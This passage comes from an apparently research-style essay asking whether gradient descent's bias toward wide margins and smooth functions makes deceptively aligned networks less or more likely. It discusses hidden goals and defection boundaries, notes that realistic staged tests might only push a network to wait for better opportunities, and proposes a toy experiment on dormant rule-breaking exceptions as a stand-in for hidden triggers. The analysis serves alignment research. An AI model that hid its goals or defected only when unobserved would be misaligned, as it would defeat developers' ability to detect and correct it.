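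A deceptive network's hidden goal is different, because the network uses it throughout training. The goal is the reason for the good behaviour, so removing it would increase the loss. The training data may still not determine which goal the network has. Hubinger argues that once a network deceives, it performs equally well whatever its ultimate goal is, so nothing except regularisation keeps changing the goal. The goal would then resemble w₂ in the two-weight unit, which kept its random starting value under squared error and so matched the posterior. But the network's goal when it begins to deceive is the product of all its earlier training, and we have no reason to expect it to be distributed like a random draw.

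The 0-1 posterior used in many of these experiments also has no direct counterpart for language models, because developers don't train them to zero error on a fixed dataset.

The third premise is therefore largely untested for the networks it is supposed to describe. The measured gaps should make us less confident in a number calculated from volume, but we can't use them to estimate C(D) or C(H), or even to determine which is larger.

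### Would wide margins favour honest networks?

We might be able to infer the direction of the shift from a known bias of gradient descent. The fully trained networks that Peleg and Hein studied had wider margins than random fits. If deceptive networks tended to have narrow margins, this bias would make training less likely to produce them.

The tendency of networks to favour smooth functions, which Belrose and Pope cite, suggests that gradient descent might disfavour deceptive networks, because a network that suddenly changes its behaviour must have a boundary between good and bad conduct. But that boundary affects the margin, the distance from the training inputs to the nearest boundary, only if it is close to those inputs. Suppose we could measure on a single scale how convincing an opportunity to defect looks. If the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the deceptive network changes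 its behaviour at 5, that boundary is at least 4 units from every training input. If the network's ordinary decisions, such as whether a request is harmful, have boundaries only half a unit from the training inputs, those boundaries determine the margin. The deceptive network's margin is then no narrower than that of an honest network that makes the same ordinary decisions.

Realistic tests during training could change this. If developers staged opportunities as convincing as 4.9 on the same scale, the boundary would be only 0.1 units from a training input, and a bias towards wide margins would push it away. The bias might remove the boundary and leave an honest network, or it might only move the boundary from 5 to 8 and leave a deceptive network that waits for a better opportunity.

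The bias could even favour deception, because higher scores for the correct answers can widen the margin. Deceptive networks might have higher scores if Hubinger is right that they make fuller use of what they know about the objective, or lower scores if deceiving takes up capacity, as Carlsmith suspects. We also don't know how sharply either kind of network's scores would change between inputs. And since margins explain at most part of SGD's advantage over random fits, even if we knew which kind of network had wider margins, we would not know which way training shifts the odds.

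A small experiment could test a simple stand-in for deception. The network with seven yes-or-no inputs would learn a rule from a training set that never contains a particular combination of three inputs. Some networks that fit the training set would follow the rule everywhere, and others would break it only when that combination appears. Guess and check would give the exact posterior odds between the two groups, and many training runs would give the odds under SGD. The ratio of the two would be C(D)/C(H). Repeating the experiment with longer training, different starting weights and training examples closer to the missing combination would show whether wider margins go with fewer rule-breaking networks. These networks would have a dormant exception to a rule but no goals, so the result would apply more directly to hidden triggers than to deception.
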